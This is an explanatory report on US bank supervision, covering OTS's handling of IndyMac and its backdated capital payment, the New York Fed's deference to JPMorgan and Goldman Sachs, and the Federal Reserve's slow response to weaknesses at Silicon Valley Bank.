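IndyMac specialized in Alt-A loans, which fall between prime and subprime. Lenders approve these mortgages mainly on the borrower's credit score, often with little proof of income. IndyMac also sold option ARMs, which, like WaMu's, let borrowers pay less than the interest due. An IndyMac official told the inspectors that 75 percent of its option ARM borrowers made only the minimum payment in 2006. The bank had a financial incentive to make adjustable-rate loans, which earned it 3 percent on sale that year, compared with 0.9 percent for standard mortgages.

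IndyMac had only 33 branches and therefore few ordinary depositors. It relied instead on the Federal Home Loan Bank and on deposit brokers, both of which cost more. At the end of 2007 it owed them $17 billion, just over half its assets. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC's Role in the Monitoring of IndyMac Bank* (2009) explains that this funding also makes a failure more expensive for the insurance fund. The Home Loan Bank has to be repaid first, and many brokered deposits do not pass to whoever buys the failed bank.

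The bank's capital was also hard to measure. Many of its assets had no market price, so IndyMac valued them with its own models. In September 2006 these assets equaled about 95 percent of its core capital, so a large error in the models could have wiped out much of the capital on which its capital category depended.

Investors stopped buying such loans in the second half of 2007. IndyMac had to keep $10.7 billion of mortgages it had meant to sell.

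### Five satisfactory ratings in a row

OTS examined IndyMac about once a year, with up to 40 examiners, and monitored it remotely between examinations. It gave the bank a composite rating of 2 in each of the five full examinations that began between July 2002 and January 2007. Over those years the bank's assets rose from $7.1 billion to $26.5 billion, while the number of corrective actions in OTS's reports fell from 19 to 7.

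In 2001 examiners found inflated property valuations in the division that lent to home builders, but they told managers only in conversation and memos and left the problem out of the official examination report. In 2007 they found that borrowers were paying appraisers directly, which cast doubt on the appraisers' independence, and that some appraisers had valued homes without visiting them. OTS did not require IndyMac to act on these findings.

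OTS was also slow to examine some of IndyMac's riskiest lending. The bank's Conduit Division bought loans in bulk from other lenders, including $31 billion of them in 2006. IndyMac's internal auditors reported problems in the division in 2005, and its outside auditor did so in 2006, but OTS did not examine it until 2007. One OTS examiner then thought asset quality deserved a rating of 3, but the examiner in charge thought the risk was manageable and kept the rating at 2.

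Supervisors also knew that the bank relied on costly funding. In the 2005 examination, OTS asked the board to improve its quarterly test of whether the bank could withstand a shortage of cash. An FDIC examiner later noted that Home Loan Bank borrowing had reached 34 percent of assets, which was high for a bank of that size, and an OTS examiner called these "eye-opening stats". OTS still rated liquidity 2 in January 2007.

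The Treasury Office of Inspector General concluded that OTS had taken growth and profit as evidence of capable management, much as it had at WaMu. One OTS examiner saw the flaw in this and, in an email about IndyMac's construction lending, called rising house prices "a wonderful deodorant" for sloppy underwriting.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *IndyMac's shuffle ran over depositors*, OTS officials said they had become worried about IndyMac early in 2007 and had brought its next examination forward. The examination still did not begin until 7 January 2008, after the bank had reported its first quarterly loss. On 17 January OTS lowered the bank's composite rating from 2 to 3, the first downgrade since a brief one in 2001. It cut the ratings for asset quality and earnings to 4 but left those for capital, management and liquidity at 2.

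OTS's own guidance presumed formal action against a 3-rated thrift whose condition was deteriorating rapidly. In April the examiner in charge raised the possibility with his superiors but worried that a public order would make it harder for IndyMac to raise capital. The region's assistant director replied that publicity should not decide the matter. OTS still took no enforcement action of any kind until June.

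### An invitation the FDIC declined

OTS kept FDIC examiners at a distance at WaMu, but it had wanted them at IndyMac. FDIC staff spent 8,096 hours at IndyMac from 2001 to 2003, far more than at any other bank where the FDIC was the back-up supervisor. In 2001 they persuaded OTS to downgrade a planned rating of 2 to a 3, though both agencies agreed on a 2 the following year. The FDIC's specialists also checked the models behind IndyMac's asset values, which were difficult to check from outside the bank.

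In 2004 the FDIC's case manager and capital markets specialist asked to return to the bank, and the OTS regional director supported them. The specialist wrote that OTS had "requested and begged" for the help. The FDIC's regional director refused. Other officials told the FDIC Office of Inspector General that a 2-rated bank did not normally qualify for such visits, and that there was concern that the FDIC would in effect be supplying OTS with free staff. FDIC headquarters never learned of the refusal because regional offices had to report only approved requests.

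The FDIC's examiners did not return until January 2008. By then IndyMac's managers had been valuing its assets for four years without a check from the FDIC's specialists. That spring the FDIC estimated that IndyMac needed between $1 billion and $3 billion of new capital to survive. OTS disputed the FDIC's model but had none of its own. Despite its estimate, the FDIC neither asked OTS to take enforcement action nor tried to take any itself.

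### The payment of 9 May

In April 2008 IndyMac reported that its total capital on 31 March was above the 10 percent of risk-weighted assets needed for the top capital category. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, then reviewed the quarter's accounts and proposed several corrections. Together with others left over from the 2007 audit, these would have lowered the ratio to below 10 percent.

In a telephone call on 9 May with Dochow and a partner from Ernst & Young, IndyMac's chief executive asked whether the bank could record a payment from its parent company, due that day, as if it had arrived by 31 March. Dochow agreed. The parent paid in $50 million, and IndyMac booked $18 million of it to the first quarter, the amount it needed to stay well capitalized. The parent's board had intended the whole sum for the second quarter.

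| Basis of the calculation | Total risk-based capital | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March, with the auditor's corrections and without the May payment | Below 10% | Adequately capitalized |
| 31 March, as IndyMac reported it in May | 10.26% | Well capitalized |
| 31 March, allowing for credit-rating downgrades of its securities in April | 9.27% | Adequately capitalized |
| 30 June, as IndyMac forecast on 25 June | 7.28% | Undercapitalized |

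The $18 million was tiny for a bank with $32 billion of assets. Capital rules count many home mortgages at half their value, so IndyMac's risk-weighted assets were probably between $16 billion and $32 billion. If so, the $18 million raised its capital ratio by about 0.06 to 0.11 of a percentage point.

This makes the published figures hard to reconcile. If $18 million was just enough to reach 10 percent, the ratio should have been very close to 10, not 10.26. IndyMac's filing may have omitted some of the auditor's corrections, but the Treasury Office of Inspector General did not explain the difference. IndyMac would clearly have missed the threshold without the backdating, however.

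Falling below the well-capitalized threshold would have put IndyMac's funding at risk, because an adequately capitalized bank may take brokered deposits only if the FDIC grants a waiver. IndyMac had increased its brokered deposits from about $1.5 billion in August 2007 to $6.9 billion in March 2008, more than a third of all its deposits. It also had $12 billion of certificates of deposit maturing within six months, and only about $3.5 billion of unused credit. Without the backdating, Ernst & Young would also not have approved the quarterly accounts that IndyMac had to file with the Securities and Exchange Commission by 15 May.

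Dochow approved the backdating without asking for any documents. Ernst & Young's staff told the Treasury Office of Inspector General that they had never seen a backdated capital contribution before and had accepted this one only because OTS had approved it.

### Why this was worse than delay

Much of OTS's failure at WaMu and IndyMac was delay. Delay leaves a bank's reported figures unchanged, so another agency can still act on them and Prompt Corrective Action can still apply. But when Dochow approved a false date for IndyMac's capital, he helped stop a mandatory restriction from taking effect. This was forbearance through accounting, where a supervisor spares a bank by changing the measurement that would trigger the rule.

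The backdating also took a decision away from the FDIC. Had IndyMac reported its capital correctly, it would have needed a waiver from the FDIC to keep raising brokered deposits. There was a real argument for granting one, since losing access to those deposits could have brought down a bank that was still looking for investors, but the law left that decision to the FDIC.

OTS later treated the problem as missing paperwork. Under accounting rules, a bank can sometimes count a promised payment as capital if its parent has signed a binding note before the quarter ends. IndyMac had no such note. An OTS spokesman, William Ruberry, said in the International Business Times' *U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating* that the cases amounted to "a piece of paper in a file". The parent had about $18.3 million in cash on 31 March, so it could have made the payment then. But a note dated March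 would have been false, because the parent had not promised the payment by that date. Ernst & Young did not raise the shortfall until May, and the parent's board had meant the money for a later quarter.

Besides the backdating, OTS's delay in reclassifying IndyMac kept it in the top category. In the same May filing, the bank disclosed that April's downgrades of its securities would have reduced its ratio to 9.27 percent. The Treasury Office of Inspector General thought OTS should have used this disclosure to reclassify the bank at once. OTS waited until 1 July to move IndyMac to adequately capitalized, which triggered the restriction on brokered deposits. IndyMac's forecast from the previous week would have put it a category lower still.

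### Five other thrifts and two officials

The backdating came to light when the FDIC's inspector general passed Ernst & Young's written record of the telephone call to the Treasury's inspector general, who then asked OTS about similar cases. OTS found five more, and had required only one of those five thrifts to reverse the entry.

In the most serious of these cases, the senior deputy director at OTS headquarters told regional staff in August 2008 to have a thrift's parent pay in capital and to count it as of 30 June. The regional director warned that there was no note to support this, but the senior deputy director was willing to accept that. The thrift already met the 10 percent test, but the month before, OTS had required it to hold 15 percent under a memorandum of understanding, so the agency was helping the thrift appear closer to the agency's own target. By February 2009 the thrift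 was critically undercapitalized.

At another thrift, OTS staff objected in advance, the managers backdated the payment anyway, and OTS let it stand. The backdating mattered less in some cases. One thrift would have been well capitalized without the payment, since it had overstated the risk of some of its mortgages, and another already had a ratio of 10.01 percent. The inspectors did not name the five thrifts, but American Banker's *Watchdog Report Sharply Criticizes OTS for Backdating* cited unnamed sources who identified BankUnited, a Florida lender, as one of them.

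The inspectors did not name the officials either. *OTS Official Accused of Backdating IndyMac Capital Infusion* (Calculated Risk, 2008), a blog post quoting the Wall Street Journal, identified Dochow as the regional director and reported that he had lost his duties. He went on leave and then retired. The senior deputy director went on leave on 26 March 2009. *U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating by thrifts* (Wutkowski and Poirier) reported that Scott Polakoff, by then OTS's acting director, went on leave that month pending a review.

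### What the backdating cost

In July 2009 the FDIC estimated the insurance fund's loss from IndyMac's failure at about $10.7 billion. IndyMac had paid the fund $15.5 million in premiums since 2001.

OTS officials attributed the timing of the failure to Senator Charles Schumer, who published a letter on 26 June 2008 questioning whether IndyMac would survive. Depositors withdrew $1.55 billion over the next 15 days. The letter probably brought the closure forward, but it did not make the bank insolvent. The FDIC had already found in March that IndyMac needed at least $2 billion of new investment, and the day before the letter appeared, the bank forecast that it would be undercapitalized. Dochow told the inspectors that the letter had put off potential investors, but the head of the firm that OTS had in mind said the letter had played no part in his decision.

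The backdating probably added little to the loss. It postponed the restriction on brokered deposits by less than eight weeks, and by then the bad loans were already on IndyMac's books. On 20 June the chief executive expected a loss of $120 million for the whole second quarter, about 1 percent of the eventual cost to the fund. That figure is only a rough guide to the cost of the delay, because a bank's reported losses can lag well behind a fall in the market value of its assets. The delay could have cost the fund more if new brokered deposits let uninsured creditors withdraw their money before the closure. But the estimate of the total loss was uncertain by far more than $120 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators ignored ills at IndyMac* reported that it had risen by nearly $2 billion from earlier figures.

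An earlier restriction might also have caused IndyMac to fail in May instead of July, with much the same loans and loss. The fund's loss depended far more on the years in which OTS let the lending continue. The Treasury Office of Inspector General believed that OTS should have taken enforcement action as early as its 2005 examination, when it recorded falling capital ratios and a growing concentration of risky loans. IndyMac made or bought more than $135 billion of mortgages in the following year and a half. An order then would have met the same objection as at WaMu, but it could still have changed which loans IndyMac held when it could no longer find buyers.

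## Deference to large banks at the New York Fed, 2009–2014

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banking groups for the Federal Reserve. Unlike OTS, it does not depend on fees from the banks it examines, so fees cannot explain any deference it shows them. Yet a study that its president commissioned in 2009 found its examiners too deferential. Two sources published in 2014, an inspector general's report on JPMorgan Chase and an examiner's secret recordings about Goldman Sachs, partly show whether that had changed. Neither bank failed, but the sources include evidence of how examiners talk among themselves before they send a bank a finding, which reviews of failed banks seldom capture.

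### Beim's report of 2009

In late spring 2009, William Dudley, the New York Fed's new president, asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor and former investment banker, what the institution should learn from the financial crisis. Beim worked through the summer with eight of its senior vice presidents and, according to ProPublica, interviewed dozens of employees. His confidential 27-page *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* became public in 2011, when a commission that Congress had set up to investigate the crisis posted it online.

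Beim found that officers deferred to their superiors as if in an army and kept knowledge within their own units. Many were afraid to speak up. He judged the culture too risk-averse to respond quickly to new problems. A 2026 finding about the Fed's delay at Silicon Valley Bank also referred to a "culture of risk aversion". One supervisor told Beim that he had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job. He meant regulatory capture, in which an agency grows too close to the companies it regulates. Senior officers asked Beim to delete the remark, but he refused.

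Beim's evidence of deference to banks consists mostly of insiders' opinions. According to the report, "a number of people believe" supervisors had been too deferential. Beim left those words out when he quoted the passage to a Senate subcommittee five years later, which made the opinion of some staff members sound like an established fact. Their opinion still deserves weight, since they were criticising their own institution and expected the report to stay private.

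In the same appearance, Beim distinguished two kinds of capture (*Testimony of David O. Beim*, 2014). In the strong form, the regulator gives companies something they want, such as protection from competitors. In the weak form, it fails to enforce rules they dislike. He had found much of the weak form in New York, but no evidence that the New York Fed put the banks' interests ahead of the public's.

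Beim told ProPublica that Dudley thanked him for the report and never raised it with him again. The New York Fed (2014) maintains that it built his recommendations into a reorganization that began in 2011. More senior officers took charge of the teams at the largest banks, and specialists in particular risks joined those teams permanently.

### Three examinations that never took place

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out and traded credit derivatives, which shift the risk of a borrower's default from one party to another. In 2012 it lost more than $6 billion on these derivatives, and the press called the trader responsible the "London Whale". JPMorgan still earned $21.3 billion that year, so the loss never threatened its solvency. Examiners had proposed looking into the office in three successive years, but staff at the New York Fed and the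 Board learned how large the trades were from news reports in April 2012.

The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014) describes the sequence of events. The portfolio sizes below are net face values of the contracts, not amounts at risk.

| Period | The derivatives portfolio | The New York Fed |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Earned about $170 million | Planned a review of the office's trading for its own account, but did not carry it out |
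| 2009 | Earned $1 billion | Left a full examination, which a wider Federal Reserve team had recommended, out of its plans |
| 2010 | Earned about $150 million | Planned an examination of governance and risk management, but did not carry it out |
| 2011 | Grew from $4 billion to $51 billion | Replaced almost all of its JPMorgan team |
| January to March 2012 | Grew to $157 billion | Committed much of the new team's time to a stress test |

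Much of this happened because the examiners were overloaded. They were also dealing with JPMorgan's purchase of the investment bank Bear Stearns and with new capital rules, and they had trouble arguing for more staff because JPMorgan looked healthier than its rivals. The clearest sign of deference to the bank came in 2009, when the inspector general believed the New York Fed relied too heavily on a review by JPMorgan's own internal auditors, even though a Federal Reserve team had just concluded that the office needed a full examination.

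The trades took place in JPMorgan's national bank, whose primary supervisor was the OCC. Federal Reserve guidance told examiners to discuss such risks with the primary supervisor. If the OCC then failed to act in a reasonable time, the Federal Reserve could examine the bank itself. The New York Fed never raised any of the three proposals with the OCC. Its staff described relations with the OCC as "tense", and several recalled being turned away when they tried to join one of its examinations of the office. They nevertheless assumed that the OCC was covering the risks there, but it was concentrating on a much larger portfolio of safer investments. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OCC Needs to Strengthen Supervision of Trading Activities* separately faulted the OCC.

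The New York Fed lost much of what it knew about the office because of the reorganization that was supposed to make supervision more forceful. Only two members of the old JPMorgan team stayed, and neither had worked on the office's governance or market risk. The new team had about six weeks to take over. A senior OCC examiner said he or she had needed about 18 months to learn the firm, even after joining a team that already knew it.

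The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General would not predict whether any of the examinations that were not done would have caught the weaknesses behind JPMorgan's loss. Senator Joe Manchin overstated its findings when he told a hearing that the office had concluded lax supervision contributed to the loss. The public version of the office's report is heavily redacted, but what remains gives much stronger evidence of overwork and rivalry between agencies than of timidity toward JPMorgan.

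### What Carmen Segarra recorded at Goldman Sachs

Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, joined the New York Fed on 31 October 2011 as one of the new risk specialists. The New York Fed posted her to Goldman Sachs, where she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and dismissed her in May 2012. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts from the recordings in September 2014.

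Some of the recordings concern a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander. Late on a Friday in January 2012, Goldman told the examiners that it was about to take some of Santander's shares in a Brazilian subsidiary and hold them for a few years before returning them. The arrangement reduced the capital Santander needed, and Goldman would earn a fee of about $40 million. The deal closed that Sunday. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, called it "legal but shady". Segarra found a clause that seemed to require the New York Fed's "no objection", which Silva said he had never given. When Silva asked about the clause, a Goldman executive replied that it was there for Goldman's benefit, and the examiners moved on. They later discussed sending a letter that would express concern but require nothing. It is unclear whether they sent it.

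This is only moderate evidence of deference. Spanish regulators had approved the deal, and Silva told Segarra that the New York Fed's general counsel did not want him to assert powers the institution lacked. If the general counsel was right about the law, Silva had no authority to issue an order. Stronger evidence is that the team ignored Segarra's suggestion that Goldman might have skipped anti-money-laundering checks, which Federal Reserve guidance did cover.

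The other dispute was whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. One Goldman executive had told examiners there was "no one policy per se", and another said the bank had no definition of a conflict. In April 2012, according to Segarra and another examiner, compliance specialists from other bank teams agreed that Goldman's policies fell short. Then a colleague pointed out that Goldman's code of conduct had a section on conflicts. Silva spent much of a 40-minute meeting trying to persuade Segarra to stop saying there was no policy. She refused but offered to accept being overruled once she had submitted her finding, and he fired her a week later.

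Silva preferred to say that Goldman had the "basic pieces of a policy" and had to improve it dramatically. That would still have been a criticism, so the recording does not show him clearing the bank. Two compliance experts told ProPublica that Goldman's code did not meet the Federal Reserve's guidance, which supports Segarra on the substance, though her flat statement that no policy existed was easier to attack. More troubling, Silva pressed her to change her finding before she submitted it. If he had overruled it after she submitted it, the file would have contained both her view and his reasons for rejecting it.

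The New York Fed said it had dismissed Segarra for poor performance. It pointed out that she had never been an examiner before and had demanded $7 million to settle her complaint. ProPublica acknowledged that she sometimes interrupted people and could be blunt, although one former colleague called her "a breath of fresh air". The published excerpts are a small selection from recordings that Segarra chose to make. They are good evidence of what was said in the recorded conversations, but they cannot show how typical those conversations were or why she lost her job.

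Segarra sued the New York Fed in 2013 under a federal law that protects whistleblowers at banking agencies. The New York Fed argued that the guidance behind her finding was only advisory, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, in *Carmen Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al* (2014), noted that this point mattered a great deal to her claim. It dismissed the case because the facts she alleged did not fit the statute, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2015) upheld the dismissal. Neither court ruled on whether the New York Fed had retaliated against her.

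Dudley answered questions about the recordings on 21 November 2014, at the hearing published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (2015). Legal News (2014) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren told him that "when Goldman was unhappy", he had told the lead examiner to back off. The published recordings do not support a charge that specific, because Silva attributed his restraint to the general counsel's view of the Fed's powers, not to a complaint from Goldman. Dudley denied that the recordings showed supervision failing but conceded, according to Federal Financial Analytics (2014), that regulation was not yet where it needed to be. The day before the hearing, the Federal Reserve Board had announced a review of parts of its supervision.

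### How close contact turns into deference

Beim's explanation begins with examiners' dependence on bankers to interpret the facts. The law lets examiners demand any document, but they cannot learn from documents why a bank is doing something. Around 1980, when Beim ran investment banking at Bankers Trust, the New York Fed asked him to explain swaps, then a new kind of derivative. After several hours of explanation, the officials still had only an elementary grasp of the business. Because examiners need this help, they have a reason to avoid confronting bankers, who are more forthcoming with people who do not confront them. After the Santander meeting, one examiner worried that hard questions might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals, and suggested telling the bank not to mistake "our inquisitiveness" for criticism.

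Examiners can also come to share a bank's assumptions over time, because they see the same people every day and want to stay on good terms with them. Some of the Fed's team at Goldman specialised in how the bank made its money, and Segarra said that they resisted her when she contradicted their favourable view of its compliance. Senator Sherrod Brown, who chaired the hearing, quoted a Federal Reserve supervisor who had found it "very hard to challenge" a bank that earned $4 billion to $5 billion a quarter. OTS examiners had said much the same about WaMu. Beim adds that mid-career regulators hope for better-paid jobs in the industry, and notes that Silva left for the finance company GE Capital in 2013. Although that incentive is real, Silva's later job is weak evidence of what he was thinking in 2012.

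Examiners at the New York Fed then had to agree on what to write, and they could soften a finding among themselves before the bank saw it, whereas at WaMu the bank's staff persuaded OTS to soften one. ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes* reports that Segarra's manager, Johnathon Kim, advised her to use the word "definitely" only when her colleagues agreed. Beim had warned in 2009 that this search for consensus whittled down findings and led examiners to demand less of banks.

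An examiner's finding must also pass through several layers of approval, and Beim's interviewees complained that ideas were "vetted to death". The New York Fed defends these layers as checks and balances, and it has a point, since a mistaken finding can harm a bank and damage the examiners' credibility. But reviewers have more incentive to block a criticism than to approve it, because they may be blamed for approving one that turns out to be wrong, while few people will ever hear about one that never reached the bank.

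Sometimes examiners reach no finding at all. Segarra thought her colleagues often treated holding a meeting as taking action. Beim had heard of long pre-crisis presentations on growing risks in the financial system, none of which ended with a decision about what to do. The inspector general's review of the JPMorgan team offers some independent support, since several staff did not know what their continuous monitoring was supposed to produce.

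Permanent presence explains the dependence and the shared assumptions better than it explains the consensus-seeking and the layers of approval, which could exist in any cautious hierarchy. Supervisors can also defer to a bank without a permanent presence there, as OTS did with WaMu, which it visited once a year until 2006.

### The case for staying close

In a 1997 study for the New York Fed, Beim had recommended continuous monitoring instead of a single year-end examination, and he never argued for keeping examiners away from banks. His swaps story also supports close contact, because an examiner who knew the bankers only through their paperwork would have understood even less.

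The JPMorgan case supports him. The inspector general credited continuous monitoring with identifying the risks in the Chief Investment Office years before the loss. The New York Fed then failed to examine the office or discuss it with the OCC. At Goldman, the examiners heard about the Santander deal before it closed because the bank emailed them. An outside analyst would probably have learned of it much later, if at all.

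Regulators usually move examiners to a different bank every few years to limit how attached they become, but the 2011 reorganization showed the drawbacks of moving nearly everyone at once. One official suggested staggering the departures next time. Beim instead wanted the New York Fed to hire independent-minded people and assess them on their willingness to disagree. He also asked Congress to bar regulators from working in the industry they had regulated until three years after they leave. A ban that long could make it harder to recruit people with the market expertise that the JPMorgan team needed.

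The New York Fed hired specialists of the kind he described, but Segarra's experience suggests it was slower to change how it judged them. Kim praised her work and knowledge, then told her that producing results was only one part of doing a good job, and the other was making sure her colleagues felt "heard and respected".

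## What supervisors found at Silicon Valley Bank and what they did, 2018–2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), in Santa Clara, California, took deposits from technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that financed them. SVB's examiners kept to the required schedule, unlike the New York Fed, which had planned examinations of JPMorgan's trading office but never carried them out. They also regularly sent the bank written findings, several of them about the weaknesses that caused it to fail in March 2023. Most of the delay came after the findings were sent. The exception was interest-rate risk, a problem examiners noticed two years before they wrote a finding about it.

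SVB had a California charter and was a member of the Federal Reserve System, so it was supervised by both the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (the San Francisco Fed) and California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI). The Federal Reserve wrote a review of its own supervision in less than seven weeks and released examination documents that it normally keeps confidential. The DFPI followed on 8 May with its *Review of DFPI's Oversight and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The fullest list of dates is in *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which also examined the JPMorgan case.

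### Growth under the regional supervisors

SVB's assets grew from about $50 billion at the end of 2017 to $208.6 billion at the end of 2021. Venture capital was plentiful in those years, and start-ups deposited the money they raised. Deposits rose from $103.2 billion to $191.4 billion in 2021 alone. Most of this money was in accounts far above the FDIC's $250,000 insurance limit, and by the end of 2022 more than 94 percent of deposits were uninsured.

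The bank put much of the money into Treasury bonds and government-backed mortgage securities, and its securities holdings grew from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion in 2021. These bonds were very unlikely to default, but many would not be repaid for years, and long-term bonds lose value when interest rates rise because newer bonds pay more. SVB classed $98 billion of them as "held to maturity". A bank that intends to keep a bond until it is repaid may report it at roughly what it cost, so a fall in the bond's market value does not reduce the bank's reported equity.

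Until 2021, SVB belonged to the Federal Reserve's regional group, for banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets. The San Francisco Fed assigned it a lead examiner and three or four other staff. For 2019 and 2020, a scheduling model recommended that examiners spend 50 hours a year on SVB's liquidity and about 3,000 to 4,000 on its lending.

In the examination that began in October 2018, examiners noted that the bank depended on large, irregular deposits from venture capital and private equity firms, which could withdraw them at short notice. Management had not formally addressed this risk. The examiners issued a matter requiring attention (MRA) on liquidity management in their report of 6 March 2019, then gave the bank the top liquidity score of 1 because it had ample sources of cash.

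By the next report, in April 2020, SVB had set a minimum liquidity buffer of $6 billion. Examiners again scored its liquidity 1 and now described its deposit base as generally well diversified, although its customers were still concentrated in the same industries. The 2019 finding was not among those still open when the bank failed, so supervisors had closed it by then, possibly because of the buffer. The bank had roughly tripled in size by 9 March 2023, when depositors withdrew seven times the $6 billion minimum.

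When the pandemic began, the San Francisco Fed cancelled five planned examinations of SVB. Two were about the quality of its loans, and the others were about money-laundering controls, international business and non-bank activities. None would have covered liquidity or interest rates.

Problems with SVB's technology brought examiners closest to stronger action. On 11 February 2021 they sent the bank three MRIAs (matters requiring immediate attention) on how it managed its computer systems and suppliers, and the lead examiner told the bank that an enforcement action would follow. Officials considered cutting the management rating to 3 and drawing up a memorandum of understanding, but decided to monitor the bank instead. In the report of 3 May 2021, examiners warned that SVB's growth was outpacing its risk management, but they kept the composite and management ratings at 2 and liquidity at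 1.

### A new team in 2021

In December 2020, SVB's assets passed $100 billion, the threshold for the Federal Reserve's large-bank supervision group. The Federal Reserve's review dates the bank's move into that group to February 2021, while its inspector general dates it to June, when the bank's average assets over four quarters had passed the threshold. The regional team stayed in charge until July so that it could finish the bank's annual ratings.

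The San Francisco Fed asked for 12 more staff in March 2021. The Board of Governors approved six positions in May and six in June, but the new team was not complete until August 2022, about 20 months after SVB crossed $100 billion in assets. Its members had more experience with large banks, and the time they spent on SVB rose sharply. But they were reluctant to downgrade the bank because their colleagues had just rated it satisfactory.

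### Six liquidity findings and an $18 billion gap

The new team's first major examination began on 16 August 2021 and covered liquidity. A central subject was SVB's internal stress test, which estimated how much money would leave the bank in a crisis and whether it could raise enough cash to cover the outflow. Examiners sent their letter on 2 November, 78 days after they started, with two Matters Requiring Immediate Attention (MRIAs) and four Matters Requiring Attention (MRAs).

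According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, which summarises the letters, examiners objected that the test assumed a slow-developing crisis and relied on comparisons with banks unlike SVB. SVB also did too little to separate deposits likely to leave from those likely to stay. Its contingency plan for raising cash rested on unrealistic assumptions, and it had not tested its sources of funding well enough. In the MRIAs, examiners required a plan to correct these faults and criticised the staff and auditors who were supposed to check the bank's liquidity management.

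These were weaknesses by the standards for banks of any size. Yet the liquidity score stayed at 1 for another 288 days, until 17 August 2022, when it fell only to 2. In the letter giving the new score, examiners wrote that the bank's liquidity, even under stress, reflected "a sufficient buffer".

SVB had built a better stress test in response to the supervisors' findings, and by July 2022 the results were poor. From 1 July, a federal rule required SVB to hold enough cash and readily saleable assets to cover 30 days of modelled withdrawals. On 31 August, it was about $18 billion short. On 30 September, it was about $23 billion short of what it would need to cover 90 days.

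Supervisors accepted the bank's view that the gap in its 30-day liquidity test was only "operational". SVB owned plenty of bonds but had not arranged ways to turn enough of them into cash quickly. It planned to expand its borrowing arrangements by the end of 2022. In October, it changed two of the test's assumptions, which reduced the amount it needed for 30 days by about $8 billion and $5 billion respectively. Supervisors knew about the changes and planned to assess them in the liquidity review that began in January 2023.

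The 2021 findings had made SVB measure its liquidity risk properly. The new measurement exposed a shortfall of many billions of dollars, but supervisors did not then require the bank to close it. The Federal Reserve's reviewers thought that the shortfall apparently broke the rule and justified a matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA), which, unlike the 2021 findings, would have ordered the bank to raise liquidity at once.

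### The governance downgrade and the unfinished memorandum

By the autumn of 2021, the new team also doubted SVB's management. In October and November, officials discussed cutting the management rating, then postponed the year's ratings by six months to gather more evidence. In January 2022, they told SVB's directors that the problems were urgent.

Examiners began reviewing SVB's governance on 14 March 2022 and issued three "matters requiring immediate attention" on 31 May. They found that the board did not oversee risk adequately, the risk-management programme was ineffective and internal auditors did not challenge management enough. SVB had 90 days to respond, until 29 August. On that day its directors received a summary of gaps in the bank's risk management, two years after SVB began preparing for the large-bank standards.

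SVB had to reply and assess the gaps by the deadline, but it did not have to finish fixing them. Supervisors could have sought an order limiting the bank's risks while it made the fixes, but they did not. They also chose not to cite SVB for lacking a chief risk officer, a post federal rules required it to fill. The previous officer left in April 2022 after both supervisors and SVB concluded that she lacked the necessary experience. The bank did not fill the post until December, though supervisors gave it credit for searching.

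On 17 August 2022, in the same letter as the liquidity score, supervisors lowered SVB's composite and management ratings from 2 to 3. They rated its parent company, SVB Financial Group, "Deficient-1" for governance, the third of four grades. The lowest grade was for firms whose safety was already under threat, and supervisors agreed that SVB's was not. In September the Board of Governors declared the group "not well managed", which restricted its acquisitions and other expansion but did not require it to change its bonds or deposits.

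A Deficient-1 grade normally leads to an informal enforcement action, and supervisors announced a memorandum of understanding in the August letter. It would have covered the liquidity findings of 2021 and the governance findings of 2022. Staff in San Francisco, the Board's supervisors and lawyers, and California's DFPI had to review the text. They also paused to consider whether to add findings from upcoming examinations. When the bank failed, 205 days after the downgrade, the memorandum was still a draft and was being returned to the DFPI for another review.

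The seven months the Federal Reserve spent on SVB's informal action were not unusual. It spent ten months on one for another large institution in the same period. Even a signed memorandum would have helped only if SVB had complied quickly.

### Two years to a finding on interest rates

Banks use two main measures of interest-rate risk. One estimates how a change in rates would affect income over the next year. The other, the economic value of equity, estimates how it would affect the value of the bank's assets minus its liabilities. The second gives a better warning for a bank with many long-term bonds. SVB's managers concentrated on the income measure, which projected higher profits if rates rose. The estimated change in economic value exceeded the bank's own limits for most of the period from September 2020 to October 2022.

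Examiners noticed these breaches in the annual examinations of 2020, 2021 and 2022. In 2020, one proposed an advisory about the bank's failure to respond to them, and in 2021, one proposed an observation about poor testing of the model's assumptions. Both were only advice, and SVB's score for sensitivity to market risk remained 2.

SVB then increased its exposure to rising interest rates. In March 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising rates from near zero, the bank started removing its hedges against higher rates because its managers expected rates to fall again. By July it had removed them all. In April it also began to assume that its deposits would stay longer, which reduced the risk its model reported but did not change its holdings. SVB had discussed this change with supervisors in January, and in April it showed them its own list of weaknesses in its management of interest-rate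 risk. The supervisors recorded no concern and did not change their examination plan.

In June 2022 a surveillance team at the Board of Governors named SVB's parent among the firms with the highest unrealised losses on their bonds. It warned that such firms might have to sell at a loss if depositors withdrew their money. Yet in the August ratings letter examiners treated the securities as a strength, noting that 64 percent of assets were in cash and fixed-income securities, mostly issued or backed by the government. Government backing reduced the risk of default but did not protect the bonds from losing value when rates rose. The supervisory team had considered a full examination of interest-rate risk in 2022 but postponed it to the third quarter of 2023 to deal with governance and liquidity first.

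SVB did not receive a finding on its interest-rate risk model until 15 November 2022, almost two years after the start of the examination in which examiners proposed the first advisory. The finding was a matter requiring attention (MRA), not a matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA). It said the model was unreliable because SVB's interest income was falling when the model had predicted a rise. Examiners also decided to downgrade the bank's score for sensitivity to market risk to 3. They planned to notify SVB by letter in early 2023 but never sent it.

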